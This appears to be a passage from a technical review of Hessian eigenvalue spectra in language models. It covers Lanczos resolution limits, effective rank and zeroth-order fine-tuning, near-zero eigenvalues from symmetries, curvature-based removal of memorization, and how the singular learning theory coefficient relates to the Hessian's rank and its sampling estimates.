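They counted every estimated eigenvalue between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. In 3-bit training, the share of such eigenvalues rose from 7% to 41%, and the largest eigenvalue ended near 6. With a largest eigenvalue of 6, a depth of 100 resolves eigenvalues down to about 0.0006 at best, and to about 0.0024 if negative eigenvalues halve the effective depth. The 0.001 threshold is therefore close to the method's resolution limit. The largest eigenvalues also shrank during training. If the whole spectrum shrank in proportion, more eigenvalues would fall below the fixed threshold even though the spectrum's shape stayed the same.

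The 200 random vectors did not improve the resolution. Li and colleagues computed 20,000 matrix-vector products per spectrum, about 17 times as many as Meterez and colleagues. A single longer run with a fraction of these products would have shown much more of the tail, if they had been able to store its vectors.

Other studies replace the Hessian with a more manageable matrix. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) computes second derivatives with respect to the singular values of each weight matrix in a version of Llama 2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 singular values. The study also leaves out curvature between layers. The resulting eigenvalues stay below a power-law curve in the bulk of the spectrum, but they describe only a tiny part of the parameter space.

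Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC and about 20 million tokens to estimate the loss curvature along different directions in the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B. At layer 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of these directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly. When they removed the flattest directions from the weights, the model reproduced much less memorized text. They explain that a memorized passage can have high curvature of its own, but in a direction that few other passages share, so the average curvature in that direction is low.

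### Do large negative eigenvalues indicate unmemorized text?

Granziol and Juarev interpret the very large negative eigenvalues of the 120-billion-parameter model as a sign that it has not memorized the text. They say this may help explain hallucination, but they call the plot only indicative.

The first claim has some basis. If the model had memorized the text perfectly, the remainder of the Hessian, which produces all the negative curvature, would be zero. Large negative eigenvalues therefore imply that the model doesn't predict the text perfectly, but this is true of almost all text, and the average loss from a single forward pass would also show it.

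Negative curvature is also common in ordinary training. Cai and colleagues found an instability that does not depend on the learning rate, which they call the edge of convexity, in every pretraining run they examined. The Llama model and the small transformer of Meterez and colleagues had negative eigenvalues too. The question is why the negative eigenvalues in the largest models are so large, and there are several possible reasons besides a lack of memorization:

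- With only 64 tokens of text, the model makes many predictions from little context, so its errors are larger.
- The standard version of WikiText-2 has extra spaces around punctuation and a placeholder for rare words, which may be unlike the model's training text.
- OpenAI trained the model further for reasoning and tool use, which may have moved it away from a minimum of the loss on plain text.
- The finite-difference products may be mostly noise.

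Granziol used exact products, so noise from finite differences can't explain the result for the 70-billion-parameter model. That model had also been fine-tuned for reasoning, so further training could explain both results.

The best evidence for the memorization reading comes from Pythia-12B, which has had no such further training. With 20 Lanczos steps on text from the Pile, its negative eigenvalues disappeared as Granziol used more of the data. On Wikipedia text they shrank but remained large. Granziol describes Wikipedia as data the model was not trained on, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia. The difference could therefore come from the type of text or the size of the sample.

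Sample size may matter less for smaller models. Granziol and Juarev increased the sample for Pythia-160M from about 1,000 to 30,000 Pile passages and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum. But Granziol found more outliers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the sample of news text grew, and none on random tokens.

A more direct test would compare the Hessian on passages that a model is known to have memorized with the Hessian on other passages of the same length, source and average loss. Merullo and colleagues identify memorized passages in OLMo-2 by checking whether the model continues a 64-token prefix word for word. If the negative eigenvalues differed between the two sets only as much as the prediction errors did, the eigenvalues would add nothing to the loss as a measure of memorization.

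Evaluating the loss at a few points along an estimated eigenvector would also be an easy way to check whether a negative eigenvalue is genuine, since it would show whether the loss falls at all. With an eigenvalue of −82,222, moving 0.007 along the eigenvector should lower the loss by about 2, apart from the effect of the slope. The average loss on ordinary text is often only about 2 and can't fall below zero, so the curvature must change within a very short distance.

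### What each measurement can resolve

The last column of the table shows, as a share of the largest eigenvalue, the smallest eigenvalue that each Lanczos run can separate from zero. These values are best cases, because negative eigenvalues, ghosts and noise all reduce the resolution.

| Model | Parameters | Lanczos depth | Text | Resolution at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on FineWeb | 168 million | 1,200 | 10 million tokens | 0.00007% |
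| Pythia | 160 million and 1.4 billion | not stated | from about 1,000 Pile passages | clear outliers |
| Llama | 1 billion | 100 | 200,000 tokens | 0.01% |
| OLMo-2 | 7 billion | none (K-FAC) | 20 million tokens | all eigenvalues, but of an approximation to the MLP blocks |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 20 | samples of the Pile and Wikipedia | 0.25% |
| Llama fine-tuned by DeepSeek | 70 billion | 10 | 25% of WikiText or 1% of RealNews | 1% |
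| OpenAI open-weight model | 120 billion | 10 | WikiText-2 in 64-token sequences | 1%, if the products are accurate |

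## What does it mean that almost all eigenvalues are near zero?

Researchers who call a language model's curvature "low-rank" may mean that few eigenvalues differ from zero, that most lie below some threshold, or that the effective rank (the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue) is small. They may also mean that the directions with small eigenvalues don't matter. Low exact rank implies low effective rank, but the reverse is false, and counting small eigenvalues can't show that their directions don't matter.

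### Eigenvalues that fall as one over their rank

Suppose a matrix has 168 million eigenvalues, the number of parameters in Meterez and colleagues' transformer, and the i-th largest eigenvalue is 1/i. The trace is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/168,000,000, or about 19.5. The effective rank, which is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, is also about 19.5 because the largest eigenvalue is 1.

| Claim | In this example |
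|---|---|
| The exact rank is low | False: the smallest eigenvalue is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so none is zero |
| Most eigenvalues are below a threshold | True for a millionth of the largest (only 0.6% lie above it), false for a billionth (all lie above it) |
| The effective rank is low | True: 19.5 out of 168 million |
| The flat directions don't matter | The eigenvalues alone can't settle this |

The 20 largest eigenvalues add up to only 18% of the trace, so an effective rank of 19.5 does not mean that about 20 directions hold most of the curvature. The eigenvalues below a millionth of the largest add up to 26% of the trace, because there are so many of them.

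The example is only an illustration. The measured tail has a similar slope, but the head departs from this law, and the effective rank depends heavily on the head. If the first 8,192 eigenvalues were equal and the rest fell as one over their rank, the tail would have the same slope as in the example, but the effective rank would be about 90,000 and every eigenvalue would be more than a millionth of the largest.

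The measurement that reaches furthest into the spectrum so far gives a rough lower limit on the effective rank. Halder and colleagues found that about half of the 168 million eigenvalues of a preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix were larger than 4 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest. Even if each were only that large, together they would contribute roughly 30 to the effective rank, and the largest ones could add much more.

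### Evidence from fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) increased interest in the effective rank of language models. It introduced MeZO, an optimizer that saves memory by never computing a gradient. MeZO shifts all the parameters by a small random vector, then by its opposite, and measures the loss each time. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along that vector, and MeZO moves the parameters downhill along it in proportion to the slope.

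If the random vector z has independent standard normal entries and g is the gradient, the step is −η(zᵀg)z. On a quadratic loss, the expected change in the loss is

−η‖g‖² + ½η²(‖g‖² tr H + 2gᵀHg).

For gradient descent, the second-order term is ½η²gᵀHg, which is at most ½η²λ₁‖g‖². For MeZO, it is at most r + 2 times that limit, where r is the effective rank, so MeZO may need a learning rate r + 2 times smaller. If all the eigenvalues were equal, r would be the number of parameters, and MeZO could never fine-tune a model with billions of parameters. With r = 19.5, it would need only about 21 times as many steps as gradient descent.

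In practice the slowdown was modest. On a model with 13 billion parameters, the best of three MeZO variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for fine-tuning with Adam. Tuning only a small set of added parameters did not make MeZO much faster, which also suggests that the number of parameters does not limit its speed. MeZO worked only when the inputs included a prompt that made the task resemble pretraining.

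Malladi and colleagues assumed that a matrix of effective rank at most r bounds the Hessian from above throughout a neighborhood of the current parameters. They did not measure r, calling the measurement "prohibitively expensive". To support the assumption, they pointed to other neural networks, whose Hessians have a few outlier eigenvalues and a bulk near zero, and wrote that the number of outliers is an upper bound on the effective rank. The bound holds only if the bulk adds little to the trace. For example, one eigenvalue of 1 and 168 million eigenvalues of 10⁻⁶ give one outlier but an effective rank of 169.

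*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of coordinates in a random subspace can work about as well as fine-tuning every parameter. About 200 coordinates were enough for RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters. A random subspace this small can contain a good solution only if the set of good solutions has nearly as many dimensions as the parameter space, so the task must constrain few directions. This is consistent with a low effective rank, but it is not a measurement of the eigenvalues.

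In *DPZero*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the assumption to private fine-tuning, which adds noise so that outsiders can't tell which examples a model was trained on. Their version bounds the Hessian from below as well as above, so negative eigenvalues add to the effective rank instead of canceling positive ones. They also note that the assumption allows full-rank matrices, such as one whose i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i. For that matrix, the effective rank r grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, from 19.5 at 168 million to about 26 at 120 billion. MeZO's success is therefore compatible with a Hessian that has no zero eigenvalues.

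Later work has mostly kept the assumption without testing it. Park, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, require it only in a smaller neighborhood, but checked their theory on artificial quadratic losses with at most 1,024 parameters. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) adopts MeZO's assumption and adds a separate effective rank for each parameter block.

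Two studies have each measured one of the two quantities in the ratio. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) estimated the trace of the Hessian during fine-tuning of RoBERTa and found that it fell. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) used the Lanczos method to estimate the largest eigenvalue in LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, and found that about 500 training examples gave stable estimates. We can't combine the results because they describe different sets of parameters.

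Measuring both the trace and the largest eigenvalue for one model should now be feasible. In the 1/i example, a single random vector would estimate the trace with a typical error of about 9%, and a short Lanczos run would find the largest eigenvalue. A real Hessian would also require separating positive from negative curvature. Even then, a measurement at one point could refute the assumption but not confirm it for a whole neighborhood.

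Evolution strategies, a related method, also work with surprisingly few random vectors. They test a population of random perturbations and combine them according to how well each one does. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that populations of 30 are enough for models with billions of parameters. A larger population averages out noise that would otherwise push the parameters along curved directions and lower the reward. Once this penalty is small, increasing the population further helps little. The gain per step leveled off in this way when a language model was learning to solve Sudoku puzzles. This result supports the link between noise and curvature, but many different spectra could produce it.

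### Zeros caused by too little text

Some eigenvalues are zero because the measurement uses a limited number of tokens. With N predicted tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank at most N(V − 1), because each predicted token adds at most V − 1 to the rank.

For the 10 million tokens and 8,192-token vocabulary of Meterez and colleagues, the limit on the rank is about 82 billion, almost 500 times the number of parameters, so it has no effect. In fine-tuning, the limit can be far smaller than the number of parameters. If a training set has 1,000 examples with one answer token each, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the rank is at most 50 million. In a model with 13 billion parameters, at least 99.6% of the eigenvalues must then be exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. If the loss compares only two possible answer words, the rank is at most 1,000.

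A limited sample can also lower eigenvalues even when it is large enough that none of them has to be zero. At most positions, the model gives high probability to only a few tokens, and the others add very little curvature. If about ten tokens per position mattered, a million tokens of text would provide about 10 million directions with substantial curvature, far fewer than 168 million. Halder and colleagues used one million tokens, so the sample size may explain some of the very small eigenvalues they found. Repeating the run with 10 million tokens would test this.

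The limit does not apply to the full Hessian, because the remainder can have high rank even for one example, as in the two-parameter model at a = b = 0.

### Weakly broken symmetries

More data can't remove flat directions that come from the architecture. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) argue in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that most near-zero eigenvalues come from symmetries that hold only approximately.

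They start with a linear network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. We can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, without changing the output. One of their networks has 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and 460 parameters. M has 400 entries that can vary independently, which gives 400 directions with zero curvature and leaves 60 curved ones.

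Real networks apply a nonlinear function to the hidden neurons. Kühn and Rosenow introduced one gradually by multiplying negative values by 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 gives the linear network and ε = 1 gives ReLU. They measured the Hessian where the network fits its data perfectly, which makes the Hessian equal to the Gauss-Newton matrix. For small ε, a step along a direction that was a symmetry of the linear network changes the output at a rate proportional to ε. Gauss-Newton curvature depends on the square of that rate, so the eigenvalues that were zero in the linear network should grow as ε², and almost all of them did, all the way to ReLU.

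At ε = 1, the network had 63 large eigenvalues and 377 small ones. The other 20 stayed exactly zero, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant still leaves the network's output unchanged. Nearly all the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues lay outside the old symmetry subspace, while those with small eigenvalues lay almost entirely within it. Physicists call such nearly flat directions pseudo-Goldstone modes.

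Kühn and Rosenow then trained a network with 410,880 parameters to classify small photographs. After they rescaled the inputs, a linear version of this network had only 900 curved directions, and the rest were flat. Apart from nine outliers, the real network's 900 most sharply curved directions lay almost entirely outside this flat part. The first 5,000 eigenvectors of the real network's Hessian covered 95% of the 900-dimensional curved space, so the remaining eigenvectors must lie almost entirely in the flat part. This is weaker evidence, because 99.8% of a random vector would lie there too. About 7% of the flat directions came from inputs that barely vary rather than from symmetry.

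They also found the pattern in a small convolutional network, where boundary effects, rather than a nonlinearity, break the symmetry. They have not tested a language model, but they expect the explanation to extend to the fully connected parts of transformers.

A rough count suggests that symmetries could explain many of the near-zero eigenvalues in transformers. The exact symmetry between the value matrix and the output projection gives 4,096 flat directions for a head with 64-dimensional vectors. A model with 12 layers, 16 heads per layer and 168 million parameters has about 790,000 such directions, or 0.5% of the total. Approximate symmetries could contribute far more. If we removed the nonlinearity from an MLP whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input, seven eighths of its directions would be flat. MLPs hold about 60% of the model's parameters, so this would be about half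 of all directions. However, the nonlinearity in a trained transformer may give many of these directions too much curvature for the approximation to be useful.

One could test this explanation by computing the leading eigenvectors of a single MLP's block and checking whether they overlap little with the symmetry directions. The whole model's eigenvectors would be less informative because the steepest ones at small and medium batch sizes lie mostly in the unembedding, so they would overlap little with the MLP's symmetry directions anyway.

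*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a near-zero bulk at random initialization from a different kind of symmetry, which appears only after averaging the Hessian. It also reports that residual connections, which all standard transformers have, can remove some flat directions. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a penalty on large weights can make a direction look flat even though the error curves along it. If the error curves downward and the penalty curves upward by the same amount, the total curvature is zero. Meterez and colleagues trained without this penalty, called weight decay, so it does not affect their spectra.

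### What happens when the flat directions are removed

A small random step hardly ever does damage when most directions are flat. Ignoring the slope, a random step of length one raises a quadratic loss by half the average eigenvalue, on average. For the 1/i spectrum scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 100, that rise is about 0.000006, compared with 50 for a step of the same length along the direction of greatest curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines whether this flatness protects a model's safety training from later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. It would if the updates were random, but real fine-tuning updates systematically deviate from the predictions for random updates.

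Merullo and colleagues tested the importance of flat directions by removing them. They used K-FAC to break each MLP gate and up matrix in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B into components. Each component is the outer product of an eigenvector of the gradient covariance and an eigenvector of the input covariance, and its K-FAC eigenvalue estimates its curvature. They kept the highest-curvature components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

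| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text word for word | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations word for word | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Recalling facts without a source (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source provided | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Across the main tests, the edited model kept 66% to 74% of its original score on mathematics, 74% to 86% on recalling facts, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. In a separate set of tasks, multistep arithmetic fell much further, from 29.2% to 11.6%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly kept facts of a common type, such as a country's largest city,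 but its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%.

Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, a modest increase of about 0.18 in the average loss, while one ability disappeared almost entirely. This can happen because the loss is averaged over all the text. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for all other text, and the passage makes up one ten-millionth of the data, the average curvature is 0.00001.

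However, the edit removes more than the flattest directions. The removed components held 40% of the estimated curvature, so many of them had curvature that was not close to zero. In the 1/i example, the first 68,000 eigenvalues would account for 60% of the trace, and the edit would remove the components for the other 99.96% of eigenvalues. Setting a component to zero can also be a large step, which can raise the loss substantially even along a nearly flat direction.

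Another edit did almost as well without using curvature. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components of MLP matrices with the smallest singular values, recitation fell to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, at a similar perplexity. In a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, the K-FAC edit worked better on quotations, reducing recitation to 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. They also used memorized text to choose which layers to edit. The experiment therefore shows that directions with low average curvature can matter, but not that low curvature is the best way to find those used for memorization. They caution that the model may use some of these directions for precise calculation rather than for recalling memorized answers.

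### Where the remaining loss lies

A direction can also matter because the model has not finished learning along it. If the loss has slope s and curvature λ along an eigenvector, moving to the minimum in that direction lowers the loss by s²/(2λ), so the reduction is larger in flatter directions for the same slope. The sum of these reductions over all eigenvectors is the total loss that training could still remove if the quadratic approximation held everywhere.

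Meterez and colleagues estimated how this remaining loss divides among the eigenvectors by starting Lanczos runs from the gradient. At the final checkpoints, s²/λ fell with rank i roughly as i^(−β) in the tail, with β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the preconditioned Hessian.

With an exponent this small, the contribution per direction falls slowly with rank, while each tenfold range of ranks contains ten times as many directions as the one before. Ranks 10⁶ to 10⁷ therefore account for 6 to 8 times as much remaining loss as ranks 10⁵ to 10⁶ by the Gauss-Newton estimate, and 2.5 to 5 times as much by the Hessian estimate. The flat directions in this range would then contain much of what the model has yet to learn, even though each contributes very little.

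Theories of learning with power-law spectra commonly assume that β is greater than 1, so that the sum converges and a limited number of leading directions hold most of the remaining loss. When β is below 1, the number of parameters matters, and Meterez and colleagues argue that training behaves like a finite-dimensional problem. In such a problem, the initial error eventually decays exponentially, and most of the remaining error comes from sampling noise, which averaging reduces in proportion to one over the training time. They found approximately this one-over-time rate in nearly all of their tuned runs.

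Training may not be able to achieve the possible reduction in loss along flat directions. At a fixed learning rate, progress along a direction is proportional to its curvature, so a direction with a millionth of the largest curvature takes about a million times as many steps. The estimated minimum along a flat direction may also be so far away that the quadratic approximation no longer holds there.

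Sampling noise could also make β look small. If the gradient comes from N tokens and the model's probabilities are roughly right, noise adds about λ/N to the average of s² along each eigenvector. Dividing by λ leaves 1/N at every rank, which corresponds to β = 0. If the gradient came from the same 10 million tokens as the matrix-vector products, noise alone would add about 0.5 to the apparent remaining loss over the first 10 million directions. One could remove this effect on average by computing the gradient on two separate samples and replacing s² with the product of the two gradients' components along each eigenvector.

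## How does the learning coefficient depend on the Hessian's eigenvalues?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Fisher matrix has no inverse, measures complexity by how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The learning coefficient is the exponent of this shrinkage. At a minimum of the loss, it depends on how many Hessian eigenvalues are exactly zero and on the higher derivatives of the loss in the flat directions, but not on the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues. The usual sampling estimate does depend on those sizes, so it can be far from the true value.

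### Volume near a minimum

Suppose that w* is a local minimum of the expected loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of L(w*). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient λ as the exponent in

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) for small ε,

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m = 1, dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ, and each halving of ε takes λ more bits of information to locate the remaining parameters. Since λ now stands for the coefficient, we write h₁, h₂ and so on for the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and d for the number of parameters.

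If all d eigenvalues hᵢ are positive, the loss near w* exceeds its minimum by about ½ Σ hᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the displacement along the i-th eigenvector. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of these lengths, and so to ε^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂···h_d). The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient, so λ = d/2, half the number of parameters. Making one eigenvalue a million times smaller makes the constant factor c a thousand times larger but leaves λ unchanged.

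Changing the units of the parameters doesn't affect λ either. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants. A model's raw and preconditioned Hessians have different eigenvalues, but λ is the same for both.

### What the coefficient governs in Bayesian learning

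A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters w. After n training examples, it multiplies the prior density at each w by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral of this product over the region, so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability.

The exponential is close to its peak only where the loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n), and the free energy is about

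nLₙ(w*) + λ log n.

A learner with few examples may therefore prefer a minimum with a higher loss and a lower λ. For example, if one minimum has a loss 0.001 lower than another's and a coefficient 10 higher, the learner prefers it only once 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples. The coefficient also sets the leading term of the Bayesian generalization error, which is why *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats methods for estimating either quantity as methods for estimating both.

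Lau and colleagues say that the theory establishes the preference for low λ only for Bayesian learning, but they suspect that it also holds for training by gradient steps, which language models use. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove a bound for any training method that ends near a global minimum of the expected loss. With high probability, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most 96√(2λLB/n) plus small corrections, where L and B are constants of the problem. With L = B = 1, this bound is above 1 unless there are more than 18,000 examples per unit of λ. The proof first derives the bound with the Hessian's rank in place of 2λ. Because the rank is never larger than 2λ, that version is at least as tight.

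### Three losses with two parameters

Each of these losses has a minimum of zero at the origin.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Rank | Area with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | 1 | proportional to ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| x²y² | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 |
| x² + 10⁻⁸y² | 2 and 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 10,000πε | 1 |

For the loss x² + y⁴, the region with loss below ε has a width of about √ε along x and ε^(1/4) along y, so its volume scales as ε^(3/4). A direction with quadratic growth therefore adds ½ to λ, and one with quartic growth adds ¼.

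For x²y², the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, and the table gives its area within the square where x and y are between −1 and 1. The logarithm means that m = 2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a small model with this loss, whose output is a + b − ab, which equals 1 at a = b = 1. Changing either parameter alone from there has no effect on the output, so each has a coefficient of 0 by itself. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0, which separate measurements of the two parameters would miss.

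For x² + 10⁻⁸y², any practical measurement would give a Hessian rank of 1, because the smaller eigenvalue is below the resolution of even a 1,200-step Lanczos run. But λ is 1, because it is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero. If y can only range from −1 to 1, the area where the function is less than ε shrinks in proportion to √ε until ε falls to about 10⁻⁸, and in proportion to ε after that.

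Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose a learning coefficient at a finite loss scale, λ(ε), defined as the slope of log V against log ε. For the one-parameter loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, the coefficient is about ¼ when ε is far above c⁴ and ½ when it is far below. (The crossover is at c⁴ because both terms equal c⁴ at w = c. The paper prints it as c^(1/4).) They consider the choice of ε an open problem, and suggest that it could be based on, for instance, the variation between models trained on the same task from different random seeds.

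### Bounds from the rank

The rank r of the Hessian at a minimum limits λ from both sides:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Both bounds follow from the splitting lemma, which Muta and Imaizumi use to prove the lower one. Near the minimum, a smooth change of coordinates turns the excess loss into ‖u‖² + R(v). Here u has r coordinates, v has the other d − r, and R is a nonnegative remainder whose second derivatives are all zero at the minimum. The change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged.

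Every point with excess loss below ε has ‖u‖² < ε, so the volume of these points is at most a constant times ε^(r/2). This gives the lower bound λ ≥ r/2.

The upper bound uses the fact that R starts at fourth order or higher. If its lowest-order terms were cubic, they would change sign when v does, and R would be negative on one side. R is therefore at most K‖v‖⁴ for some constant K. All points with ‖u‖² < ε/2 and K‖v‖⁴ < ε/2 have excess loss below ε, and their volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4). The blog post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* proves this bound by a similar argument. Its first version had (d − r)/3 as the last term, and Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement to (d − r)/4.

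The bounds are far apart when most eigenvalues are zero. With d = 168 million and r = 1 million, λ can be anywhere from 0.5 million to 42.25 million. If the other 167 million eigenvalues were tiny but positive, λ would be exactly 84 million, above this range. No measurement can distinguish these tiny eigenvalues from zero if they are below its resolution.

Exact symmetries narrow the range only slightly. Directions along these symmetries add nothing to λ, so we can leave them out of d − r. The symmetry between value and output matrices accounts for about 790,000 such directions in a model of this size, and leaving them out lowers the upper bound by about 200,000.

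The Hessian alone can't narrow the range further. The losses x² + y⁴ and (x + y²)² have the same Hessian at the origin, and both equal y⁴ along the y-axis. But the second loss is zero on the whole curve x = −y². The region where it is below ε is a strip of width 2√ε around this curve, so its λ is ½, the lower bound. The λ of x² + y⁴ is ¾, the upper bound.

Muta and Imaizumi compute a more realistic case, a model with 26 parameters that multiplies a 10 × 2 matrix by a 2 × 3 matrix to reproduce a target of rank one. At three sets of parameters that fit perfectly, the Hessian has rank 14, 21 and 12, and λ is 7, 10.5 and 7. λ is half the rank at the first two. At the third, one hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The loss there contains products of small numbers, as in x²y², and λ exceeds half the rank by 1.

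These results require an analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. ReLU networks don't have an analytic loss, and Muta and Imaizumi's experiments with them did not clearly support the lower bound.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

We can estimate the learning coefficient λ by averaging the loss over random nearby parameters. This is feasible in millions of dimensions, where computing the volume V(ε) directly is not. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and we draw parameters with probability proportional to exp(−t · excess loss), the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so λ is t times the average excess loss.

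The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses t = nβ and adds a term that keeps the draws near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

estimate = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) under p − Lₙ(w*)).

The inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly it favors parameters close to w*. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, as free energy theory suggests, but the theory does not determine γ. The localization term replaces a hard boundary around w*, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it ad hoc.

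The draws come from SGLD, which takes gradient steps with added noise:

w ← w − ½η[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η · ξ,

where η is the step size, ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the gradient comes from a small batch. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a 2025 paper on compressing transformers, uses a version with Adam-like step sizes for each parameter. In principle, this changes how quickly the sampler explores but not the distribution it samples, so the raw Hessian still determines the result.

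Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. But linear networks are probably a favorable case, because their exact symmetries make many directions completely flat, and such directions add nothing to the estimate whatever the estimator's settings.

### The estimate on a quadratic loss

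If the loss is quadratic, we can calculate the estimate without sampling. The distribution p is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) along the i-th eigenvector. The average excess loss in that direction is ½hᵢ times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

estimate = ½ Σᵢ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ).

An eigenvalue far above γ/(nβ) contributes about ½ to the estimate, and one far below it contributes almost nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a scale the researcher chooses. As nβ grows with γ fixed, the estimate approaches half the Hessian's rank, which is the true λ of a quadratic loss. For x² + 10⁻⁸y² with nβ/γ = 1,000, the formula gives 0.49976, about half the true value of 1. The y direction contributes ¼, half of its maximum, only when nβ/γ reaches 50 million.

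Ji and colleagues show that the finite value is also the rate at which the Bayesian free energy grows with the logarithm of the inverse temperature. With β = 1 and γ as the precision of a Gaussian prior, it measures how many directions n examples have begun to constrain. With a million examples and γ = 1, the y direction of x² + 10⁻⁸y² adds almost nothing to the estimate, even though the true λ includes it.

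The threshold varies widely in practice. Muta and Imaizumi used γ = 1, while *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) used γ = 10,000, which raises the threshold curvature 10,000-fold at the same nβ. The units of the parameters also matter because γ penalizes distance in the chosen units, although the true λ does not depend on them.

A short run has a similar effect to a larger γ, because the sampler starts at w* and needs about 1/(ηγ) steps to spread along a nearly flat direction. In Muta and Imaizumi's runs, with η = 0.0003, γ = 1 and 2,500 steps, the variance in such a direction would reach only about half of its long-run value.

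Muta and Imaizumi suggest using twice the estimated coefficient to decide how many eigenvalues to treat as nonzero, since 2λ is an upper bound on the rank. That bound holds for the true λ, but on a quadratic loss, twice the estimate is always below the rank, because every term in the sum is less than ½. The rank chosen this way would also depend on the choice of γ.

### Eigenvalues that fall as one over their rank

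Counting works best when the spectrum has a gap, so that the threshold can lie between large eigenvalues and negligible ones. Without a gap, the small eigenvalues can dominate. Suppose hᵢ = h₁/i and nβh₁/γ = 100. The formula becomes

estimate = ½ Σᵢ 100/(100 + i) ≈ 50 log(d/100).

This estimate is about 720 for 168 million parameters and about 950 for a hundred times as many. Both numbers are calculations for an idealized spectrum, not measurements of a model. No eigenvalue is zero in either case, so the true coefficients λ are 84 million and 8.4 billion. The estimate rises by only about a third when λ increases a hundredfold.

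Only 100 eigenvalues reach the threshold in this example, and together they contribute about 35 of the 720. The rest comes from millions of eigenvalues below the threshold that each contribute very little. If the eigenvalues fell as 1/i² instead, the estimate would be about 7.6, close to half the number above the threshold, and adding parameters would hardly change it.

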